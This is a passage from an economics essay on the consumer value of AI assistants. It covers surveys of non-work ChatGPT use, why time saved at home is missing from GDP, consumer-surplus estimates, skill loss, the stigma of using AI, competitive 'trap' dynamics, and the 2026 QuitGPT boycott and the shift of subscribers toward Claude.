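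Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because developers badly misjudged their speed in 2025. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from growing as quickly. In an ordinary office, the bottleneck may be a meeting, a client's reply or a manager's approval, and a better AI subscription does little to speed those up.

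An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and companies, and that cutting this to three to five years for AI would be a huge change. ChatGPT had been available for four years as of November 2026, so even on that faster schedule, large gains in national productivity might only now be starting to appear.

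## Value outside work and outside economic statistics

Workplace studies miss most of what people do with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that by mid-2025, more than 70% of messages on personal accounts were unrelated to work. When an assistant helps someone cook dinner, fix a boiler or understand a blood test, measured productivity doesn't rise, and if the account is free, neither does GDP. Surveys that ask how much people would need to be paid to give up AI capture these benefits, but they can also count a habit or a lost skill as a benefit.

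### What people use assistants for

Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, had a language model classify a sample of ChatGPT messages. In June 2024, 53% were unrelated to work. Over the next year, work messages grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages grew eightfold, which raised the non-work share to 73%. Most of the growth in non-work messages came from existing users, who used ChatGPT for personal matters more often the longer they had it.

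Three kinds of use make up nearly 80% of all messages, including those about work:

| Use | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing, translation, personal letters |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts, products to buy, recipes |

Tutoring and teaching alone account for 10.2%, more than twice the share of programming. Only 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection.

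The non-work share may have fallen since then. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 69%, while *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites 62.7%, from OpenAI's regularly updated data. The two figures may cover different months. Both exclude business accounts, so the non-work share of all ChatGPT use is lower.

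The non-work share also depends on how studies classify schoolwork. Ma and colleagues found that only 39% of Australian conversations in a public collection of chat logs were unrelated to work, but they counted academic tasks as work. A study of four other countries, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), puts coursework in its own category. In India, 61.5% of conversations were personal and 18.5% were for work, which leaves 20% for coursework. Counting coursework as non-work instead of work would raise India's non-work share from 61.5% to 81.5%.

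Claude's users are more focused on work, but according to Anthropic (2026), personal conversations make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common as usual at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

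### Why time saved at home is missing from productivity figures

Much of this is what economists call household production, meaning unpaid work people do for their own households. It includes planning a trip, repairing an appliance, helping a child with maths, filling in forms and working out whether a rash needs a doctor. In most cases, the household could have paid someone else to do it.

Productivity statistics leave out household production because its output is not part of GDP and the time spent on it is not part of working time. If an assistant cuts the time a woman spends on her tax return from three hours to one, measured productivity stays the same. If she spends the two saved hours on paid work, output and hours both rise, so productivity still hardly changes.

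GDP can fall when a chatbot benefits a consumer. Suppose someone used to pay an accountant $200 to prepare her tax return and now does it herself with a free chatbot. GDP falls by $200 unless she spends the money on something else.

Economic statistics also omit some of the time people save at work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers take their gains mainly as leisure on the job, which leaves output unchanged.

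### Measuring the time saved at home

Blank and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to measure these savings. They used 2021 to 2024 records from the research firm Comscore, which tracks browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households. They sorted websites into leisure, such as games and streaming, and productive tasks, such as education, job hunting and research.

The study estimated how much of each household's online activity in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a chatbot could do. It then grouped households by age, income and city, and compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households where a chatbot could do more of this activity and those where it could do less. Comparing households with and without ChatGPT would be misleading, because a family might start using it when a child begins college, which changes its browsing anyway.

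The estimates suggest that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing time by about 4.5 and barely changed time on productive sites. People didn't seem to be using ChatGPT itself for fun, since 80% of browsing time in the half-hour windows around its use went to productive tasks and under 8% to leisure.

To estimate efficiency from browsing time, the researchers needed to know how browsing would have changed if ChatGPT had saved no time. They used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors and online for reasons unrelated to AI. When total browsing rises by 1%, leisure browsing rises by about 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. By that pattern, the rise in leisure browsing should have come with 2.8 times as much productive browsing. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people finishing tasks faster. Their preferred estimate is that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176%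 more efficient, so an hour's task would take between 22 and 34 minutes.

That estimate is fragile. Households with one standard deviation more to gain from a chatbot increased their leisure browsing by about 4%, but were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The 4.5-fold rise comes from attributing the whole 4% to those few extra adopters. If something unrelated to ChatGPT had raised leisure browsing in these households by 1%, that would appear as a rise of about 50% among adopters.

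The margins of error are also wide. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing of 1.1 to 18 times its earlier level. For productive browsing, the interval runs from about a third of the earlier level to nearly three times that level, so the data are consistent with a large decrease or increase as well as with no change.

The study also doesn't show where the extra leisure came from. Adopters' total time on home computers rose about 3.5-fold, and their productive browsing didn't fall, so the additional hours must have come from activities Comscore couldn't track. People may have had more free time, or they may have moved their entertainment from phones and televisions to computers. The study makes it plausible that AI saves a good deal of time at home, but exactly how much is still unknown.

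PwC (2026), in a report produced with Meta, projects that such savings in unpaid household work could eventually be worth up to $330 billion a year in the United States, with AI cutting the time spent on tasks it supports by 18% to 42%. The figure depends on assumptions about future adoption, and PwC notes that it is not a direct contribution to GDP. Adding it to the surplus from surveys would count some of the benefit twice, since someone who wants $100 to give up AI for a month is presumably thinking of the chores it saves her.

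### How GDP treats three kinds of account

GDP uses prices to value what an economy produces in a year, so a $20 subscription adds $20 to household spending and a free account adds nothing.

United Nations guidance on free products cites the usual treatment of commercial television, in which the programmes don't count directly as household consumption and the cost of advertising is part of the price of the advertised goods. The same treatment applies to a chatbot with ads. If someone buys $100 running shoes and $3 of that paid for an advertisement in ChatGPT, household spending is $100. The $3 is OpenAI's share of the output, and the help the user got from ChatGPT doesn't appear at all.

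The user from the earlier example who subscribed to escape ads shows how far GDP and surplus can diverge. The amounts are per month:

| Her account | What she pays, as GDP records it | Her surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Free, no ads | $0 | $50 |
| Free, with ads | $0 | $41 |
| Paid | $20 | $42 |

Her recorded spending on AI is highest with the paid version, but she is best off with the free tier before it has ads. Total GDP may not change when she subscribes, because she has $20 less to spend on other things.

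National accountants include free services from governments and charities in GDP, often valuing them at what they cost to provide, according to another United Nations note. GDP therefore includes an hour of teaching at a state school but not an hour of tutoring from a free chatbot. A draft chapter of the new international accounting rules describes an extended account with an alternative treatment of free digital platforms, which would supplement GDP without changing the headline figure.

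### What GDP-B would add

The GDP-B measure, which *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full, goes further and adds the surplus people get from new and free goods. It treats a new product as though it had previously been on sale at its reservation price, a price so high that nobody would buy it. The product's arrival at a low price or for free then counts as an enormous price cut, which makes people better off even if their incomes stay the same. For free goods, *GDP-B* estimates the benefit using willingness to accept (WTA).

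Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017, and that including improvements in smartphones would have added 0.63.

For AI, a simple subtraction, rougher than the full GDP-B method, gives a figure between those two. The surplus grew by between $50 billion and $67 billion in the year to July 2026, depending on the adoption rate used for the earlier date. That is about 0.2% of 2024 GDP, which was $29.3 trillion.

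One objection to GDP-B is that it covers only the goods researchers have chosen to value. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) points out that every product has some surplus, and that the surplus from products left out may have fallen. Blank and colleagues cite several studies that found less activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch. If fewer experts answer questions there, programmers who relied on the forum get less value from it. A measure that adds the gains from chatbots without subtracting such losses overstates growth.

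### One billion dollars and $172 billion

The United States has about 130 million households. If 3% of them pay $240 a year for a standard plan, they spend:

130 million × 3% × $240 = $0.94 billion

The March 2026 surplus estimate of $172 billion is more than 170 times the $1 billion estimate of spending. But $1 billion is a low estimate, and the payment records suggest about $7.5 billion.

| Figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
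|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Standard plans for 3% of households | Dearer plans, extra subscriptions in the same household |
| $7.5 billion | All AI spending by 5% of adults, including design and automation tools | Anything free users gain |
| $172 billion | Stated value to users aged 18 to 64, beyond what they pay | Older users, valuations above $500 a month, harms that users don't foresee |

A product's total value to its users is the sum of their spending and their surplus. By these figures, that total is between $173 billion and $180 billion, and nearly all of it is surplus.

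A large ratio of consumer surplus to spending doesn't make AI unusual. A family that pays $50 a month for tap water might want thousands of dollars to go without it, but GDP counts only the $50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3% of the total returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. It also makes little sense to compare AI's surplus with the film industry's output, because output leaves out the value that viewers get from films beyond what they pay.

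The $172 billion is also much less certain than the spending figures because it rests on answers to hypothetical questions. It could be too low or too high. Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when they might actually have to give it up as when the question was hypothetical.

### Habit, skill, learning and loneliness

A smoker might want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes and still wish she had never started. That amount would measure how hard it is for her to stop, not how much better off smoking makes her. Valuations of AI could have the same flaw if people use it out of habit.

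OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after joining and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase could reflect a growing habit, or users could be discovering what the product is good for. The number of kinds of task can't show which, because it includes every kind a user has ever tried and so can only go up.

The best evidence on digital habits comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI assistants, which have no endless feed. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT records showed no significant change in use after a break, which might have weakened a strong habit.

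Loss of skill could distort the valuations more directly. Suppose someone can write business letters in French but finds it slow, and would want $10 a month to give up an assistant that writes them for her. Two years later she has forgotten most of her French and would want $40 a month. Her measured surplus has quadrupled, although the assistant does the same thing as before.

Doctors provide some of the clearest evidence that skills can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without it, these doctors found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the tool was an image detector rather than a chatbot. Losing a skill also matters less when the tool is always available.

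For students, though, the purpose of the work is to learn the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on the exam, when they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. Tutoring makes up a tenth of ChatGPT's messages, so the difference between these two designs matters a good deal. A student could truthfully say she would hate to lose the ordinary chatbot even though she is learning less because of it.

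The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The study randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned some people to give up AI for two weeks, and those people became slightly less lonely. The participants were ordinary frequent users rather than people who treat AI as a friend, for whom the effect could be larger or reversed.

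Users' valuations also leave out the loneliness other people may feel when someone turns to an AI assistant instead of them. If a man asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling his mother, his valuation doesn't include what the call would have been worth to her.

The usual reply to all these objections is that adults can judge their own interests better than researchers can. This is persuasive for much of what people ask AI assistants. Someone who follows a recipe finds out within an hour whether dinner was good, and someone who repairs a washing machine knows whether it works. A user may also have good reasons that no survey would record for letting a skill go or preferring a chatbot's company at 3 a.m.

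The reply is weaker when the harm comes later or is hard to notice, because people can judge whether they like an assistant more reliably than what it is doing to their abilities. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and the software developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Unrecognised harms would have to average $124.50 a month per user to cancel the whole $172 billion surplus, which seems unlikely. But the median user would accept $11.48 a month to give up AI, so a fairly small harm would leave half of all users worse off.

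## Status, fear of falling behind, and principle as reasons to buy or cancel

Few people seem to buy AI subscriptions to show off. Other people usually can't see which plan someone has, and many users would rather hide that they use AI at all. Fear of falling behind classmates or colleagues is probably a stronger motive. It also makes value harder to measure, because people will pay to keep up even when they would prefer that nobody had these tools. Some people cancel on principle. A campaign against ChatGPT in early 2026 claimed 2.5 million participants, but OpenAI kept gaining subscribers.

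### How the motives differ

In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen coined the term "conspicuous consumption" for buying expensive things so that other people notice. In 1950 Harvey Leibenstein distinguished the Veblen effect, where people want a product more because it costs more, from the bandwagon effect, where they want it more as more people own it, and the snob effect, where they want it less as more people own it.

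These effects change how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose a price cut attracts 100 new subscribers by itself, and a bandwagon effect means that every 10 new subscribers attract three more. The total is then:

100 + 30 + 9 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 143

Suppose a price cut would attract 100 new buyers if people ignored what others bought. If a snob effect means that every 10 new buyers deter three others, the cut attracts only 100 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 77. A Veblen effect also weakens the response, since some people lose interest in a product once it is cheaper. Buyers of a status good should therefore be less sensitive to price than other buyers, while people who buy because others do should be more sensitive.

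Keeping up with rivals is a narrower motive than joining a bandwagon. A person may follow a crowd because it is fun or because she trusts its judgement. A student who wants to keep up subscribes because she would be worse off without AI when her classmates use it. Someone acting on principle responds to the company's conduct and may cancel a product he likes.

| Motive | What we should see if it matters |
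|---|---|
| Showing off | Buyers let others see the plan and stay when its price rises |
| Keeping up | People feel they need AI because rivals have it, and some would prefer that nobody did |
| Principle | Sign-ups and cancellations follow news about a company's conduct |

### Why an AI plan makes a poor status symbol

An AI subscription is harder to show off than a watch or a handbag, because an email written with a $200 plan looks much like one written with a free account. Subscribers also don't behave like people buying status. Egan and colleagues found that they are very sensitive to price and that nearly all have basic plans. A bandwagon effect would fit that price sensitivity better than a snob or Veblen effect, though the availability of close substitutes can explain it without any of these effects.

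Status, if it motivates anyone, is more likely to motivate buyers of the most expensive plans. In *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, Frommer (2026) reports card data from March 2026 showing that Anthropic's average paying customer spent $63, while OpenAI's spent $22. He attributes the difference to Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans, its charges for extra usage, or both.

The extra usage probably matters a good deal. If 7.3% of Claude's payers have the Max plan, as 赵 reports, and all of them paid $200 while everyone else paid $20, the average would be only $33. Much of the spending above that must come from people who used up their allowance and bought more, which suggests they wanted the work done. The University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge* reports that British uptake of Claude's more expensive plans has been strongest among people in technical and professional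 jobs, which also suggests that people buy them for use more than for status.

Some customers may still enjoy mentioning their plan. Heavy use can also win status in some workplaces. Amazon had a leaderboard that ranked AI use, but later scrapped it. Spending records can't show whether buyers want status, because a $200 charge looks the same whatever the reason. A better test would be to offer people the same plan with or without a badge on their public profile and measure how much more they would pay for the badge.

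### Why people hide their AI use

For *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed the average student did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas adds that the students' most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while their median answer for other people was four to five.

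The researchers suspect that students are ashamed. When they asked another 98 undergraduates about admitting to AI use, some said it would make them look lazy or unable to do the work alone. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers also suggest that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI because they hear about it and see it on laptops all the time. Both explanations could be true. Hidden use is a sign of stigma, but overestimating other people's use could also push students to keep up with classmates who aren't using AI much.

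People who expect others to think less of them for using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants expected people who used AI at work to be rated as less competent and motivated, and they gave those people lower ratings themselves. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), reports that in a hiring task with real stakes, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

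Even software engineers judge each other as less competent for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical code and varied only the description of how it was written. The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

By contrast, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which using AI to write code or organise schedules attracted far less criticism than using it for social tasks. The two results are compatible, because people who use AI for a social task may look as if they don't care, while an engineer who uses it for code may only look less skilled.

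Whether people admit to using AI also depends on the audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues but not clients, and one worked for a company that encourages AI use. A lecturer wouldn't share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were "in love with AI", so in that department it may be harder to admit doubts about AI than to admit using it.

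*Would I regret being different?* (2025) offers some evidence of the same pressure. Participants explained why they had used AI for work that turned out badly, and the researchers coded 55 answers as showing coworkers' influence, compared with 29 that said AI was quicker or easier. But "everyone else was doing it" is also a convenient excuse, so these counts are weak evidence of why people use AI.

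Stigma makes it unlikely that people subscribe to impress others, but it could lead some to pay for privacy. An employee whose company provides an account may still pay for her own so that her manager can't see what she asks the assistant.

### Paying to keep up

Suppose two freelance translators compete for the same clients. If only one has a $20 AI plan, that translator takes $50 of work a month from the other. If both have it, neither gains any work. The table shows one translator's monthly gain or loss compared with a world in which the plan doesn't exist.

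| | Her rival has no plan | Her rival has the plan |
|---|---|---|
| She has no plan | $0 | −$50 |
| She has the plan | +$30 | −$20 |

Two rivals may each be $30 a month better off with an AI plan, whether or not the other has one. Both therefore subscribe, and each ends up $20 a month worse off than if neither had. In a survey, each would ask for at least $30 to give up the plan for a month, and a researcher would record $30 of consumer surplus. Yet each would pay up to $20 a month for neither of them to have it.

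The plan's only use in this example is to take work from a rival. If it also saved each translator $35 worth of time, both would gain $15 and neither would want it gone. But each would now ask for $65 to give it up while the other kept it, so the survey would still overstate each translator's gain by $50.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found cases in which users would prefer a product not to exist. The researchers recruited more than 1,000 American college students and used a random-price procedure with real stakes to measure how much they valued TikTok and Instagram.

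The researchers first asked how much money students would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much students would want if all the other participants at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants deactivate, including themselves. The researchers promised to carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

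| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would want, to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Would want, to quit when other participants quit | $40 | $36 |
| Would pay, for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Share worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

These averages also show how much students dislike being left out. A typical TikTok user is $59 better off using it than being the only one without it, but $28 worse off than if nobody had it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it, and the same calculation gives $57 for Instagram. Students who had no account would pay an average of $67 for others to quit TikTok and $39 for others to quit Instagram.

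Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to test whether students disliked technology companies in general or whether the questions had led them to a negative answer. Users still put a large positive value on having map apps. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average they gave it a 45% chance for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely were even more eager to be rid of the platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about both platforms in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

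Status goods can produce the same kind of trap. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues that used hypothetical questions, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without those brands.

### Whether AI is more like TikTok or a map

A parallel study of AI would ask students how much money they would require to give up assistants on their own, and how much they would require or pay for their whole university to give them up. The surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues asked people about giving up AI individually, so neither could detect a trap.

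Answers to the question about quitting when others also quit would be harder to interpret for AI assistants than they were for social media. TikTok is less fun once friends have left, but an assistant may be more useful to a student whose classmates have given it up. The translator above would want $30 to give up her plan whether or not her rival gave up his. Researchers would learn that she would be glad for both of them to quit only if they asked her about quitting together.

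There are some signs that people are trapped into using AI. Kale says in the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* that students feel they need AI to keep up, while peers and professors signal that using it is bad. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, yet more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. That could mean people are using something they would rather do without, or that they like their chatbots but worry about what AI will do to their jobs.

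Many uses of assistants don't involve competition, though. A person who asks for a recipe or help with a boiler loses nothing when her neighbour does the same, so for these uses AI is more like a map than TikTok. A trap seems most plausible in graded coursework, job applications and freelance work, where people compete for a limited number of places or clients.

Fear of falling behind also explains using AI better than it explains paying for it. A student whose classmates are all on the free tier can keep up without spending anything. She needs a subscription only if the paid version would give her classmates an advantage, and then the same pressure can arise at $20 a month. Companies gain from that fear. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone, which may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one. Advertising that warns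 workers they will lose their jobs to people who use AI could have a similar effect.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Its organisers reported more than 17,000 pledges to cancel, a number that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes as hard to verify.

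The campaign grew much larger after 28 February 2026, when OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for lethal autonomous operations or mass surveillance of Americans. Within days, QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later gave the organisers' total as 2.5 million, which includes people who only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott online.

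Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled a paid plan, they would have made up 5% of OpenAI's subscribers, who numbered about 50 million in June according to Michigan Public. Ordinary churn is on a similar scale. At the 3.3% monthly rate for settled customers in the American card records, OpenAI would lose 1.65 million subscribers a month without any boycott.

Independent app data show a sharp rise in ChatGPT uninstalls but little loss of users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. By 1 March, the number of daily American users was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some protesters may have kept paying.

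Receipts are a better guide to cancellations. YipitData tracked ChatGPT subscribers over six months that included the boycott, and the share who stayed was close to what ordinary churn would leave, so there is no sign of a mass departure. However, YipitData may have missed some cancellations, and it gives no figure for an earlier six months for comparison.

### Whether principle sent customers to Claude

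Claude gained from the dispute for at least a few days. By Lee's figures, its American downloads doubled between 26 and 28 February, and its revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 60%. Card records covering 28 million Americans show record numbers of new Claude subscribers in January and February, most of them on the $20 plan, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026). The same records show that OpenAI was still gaining paying customers rapidly.

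The timing makes it hard to say how many of Claude's new subscribers were acting on principle. Growth was especially fast between late January, when the press began covering Anthropic's dispute with the department, and 26 February, two days before OpenAI announced its deal. Sympathy for Anthropic could explain that growth, but it came too early to be a response to OpenAI's deal. Over the same weeks, Anthropic released new tools for paying users and ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking the arrival of ads in ChatGPT. Egan and colleagues found that new models usually bring in switchers as well.

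Surveys can't separate these causes either. In early March, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that 3.0% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. The share was 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% by early April. The rise is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the fact that ten services were tested.

Over a longer period, the pattern looks more like customers choosing a product than protesting. In Britain, Claude's share of spending on AI subscriptions rose from 7% in December 2025 to 29% in July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%, according to the University of Warwick. Part of Claude's rise came from more expensive plans, which a protester has no particular reason to buy. ChatGPT was also growing, up 55% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, according to TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows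 Massive Growth for Claude*.

The publicity doesn't seem to have given Claude an unusually good reputation among people who hadn't tried it. In June, Zou found that 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini among their own non-users. Among Claude's users, 76% did. Some people impressed by the dispute had probably become users by then, which would lower the percentage among the remaining non-users.

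Sympathy for Anthropic was far more common than cancelling ChatGPT. In a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, Morning Consult (2026) found that 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security. Most people who sympathised did not have a ChatGPT subscription to cancel.

Those who did gave up little by switching. The subscriber in the earlier example would lose only $1 of surplus a month by moving to a rival, so even a mild objection to OpenAI would be enough to make him switch. He would lose $105 a month by giving up AI altogether. His cancellation would show that acting on his objection is worth at least $1 a month to him, but it would show almost nothing about how much he values having an assistant.

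Protesters in San Francisco made much the same choice. Very few of those interviewed for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* had given up AI. Most used it regularly, and many had recently switched from ChatGPT to another assistant.

Cancelling on principle can also be a form of display, because people can publicize a cancellation even though hardly anyone could see that they subscribed to ChatGPT. People posted images of their cancelled subscriptions, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, and a *Guardian* article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) asked readers to tell at least one person why they had left.

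### Reassurance, enjoyment and company

Some benefits of AI are hard to measure but don't depend on outdoing rivals or impressing an audience. A worried parent may feel calmer after asking about a child's fever, and a programmer may simply like working with an assistant. These benefits can be added up across users, whereas an advantage over a rival is cancelled out by the rival's loss.

In each of Zou's age groups, between 28% and 38% of AI users used an assistant for companionship, with no clear trend by age. This is compatible with the finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, because someone who chats for companionship once a month counts as a user but sends few of the messages.

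How much people pay for any of this is much less certain. When Zou asked people why they turned down AI for particular tasks, cost was the main reason for information, coding and work, but distrust was the main reason for companionship. A lower price might therefore not attract many more people looking for company. For enjoyment, the best clue comes from METR's trial, where some developers turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI, though they may have been thinking of speed as well as pleasure. There is even less evidence on what people pay for reassurance.

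These motives may also be better explanations for using AI than for subscribing to it. People get reassurance and company mostly from ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT's free tier already offers without a limit.
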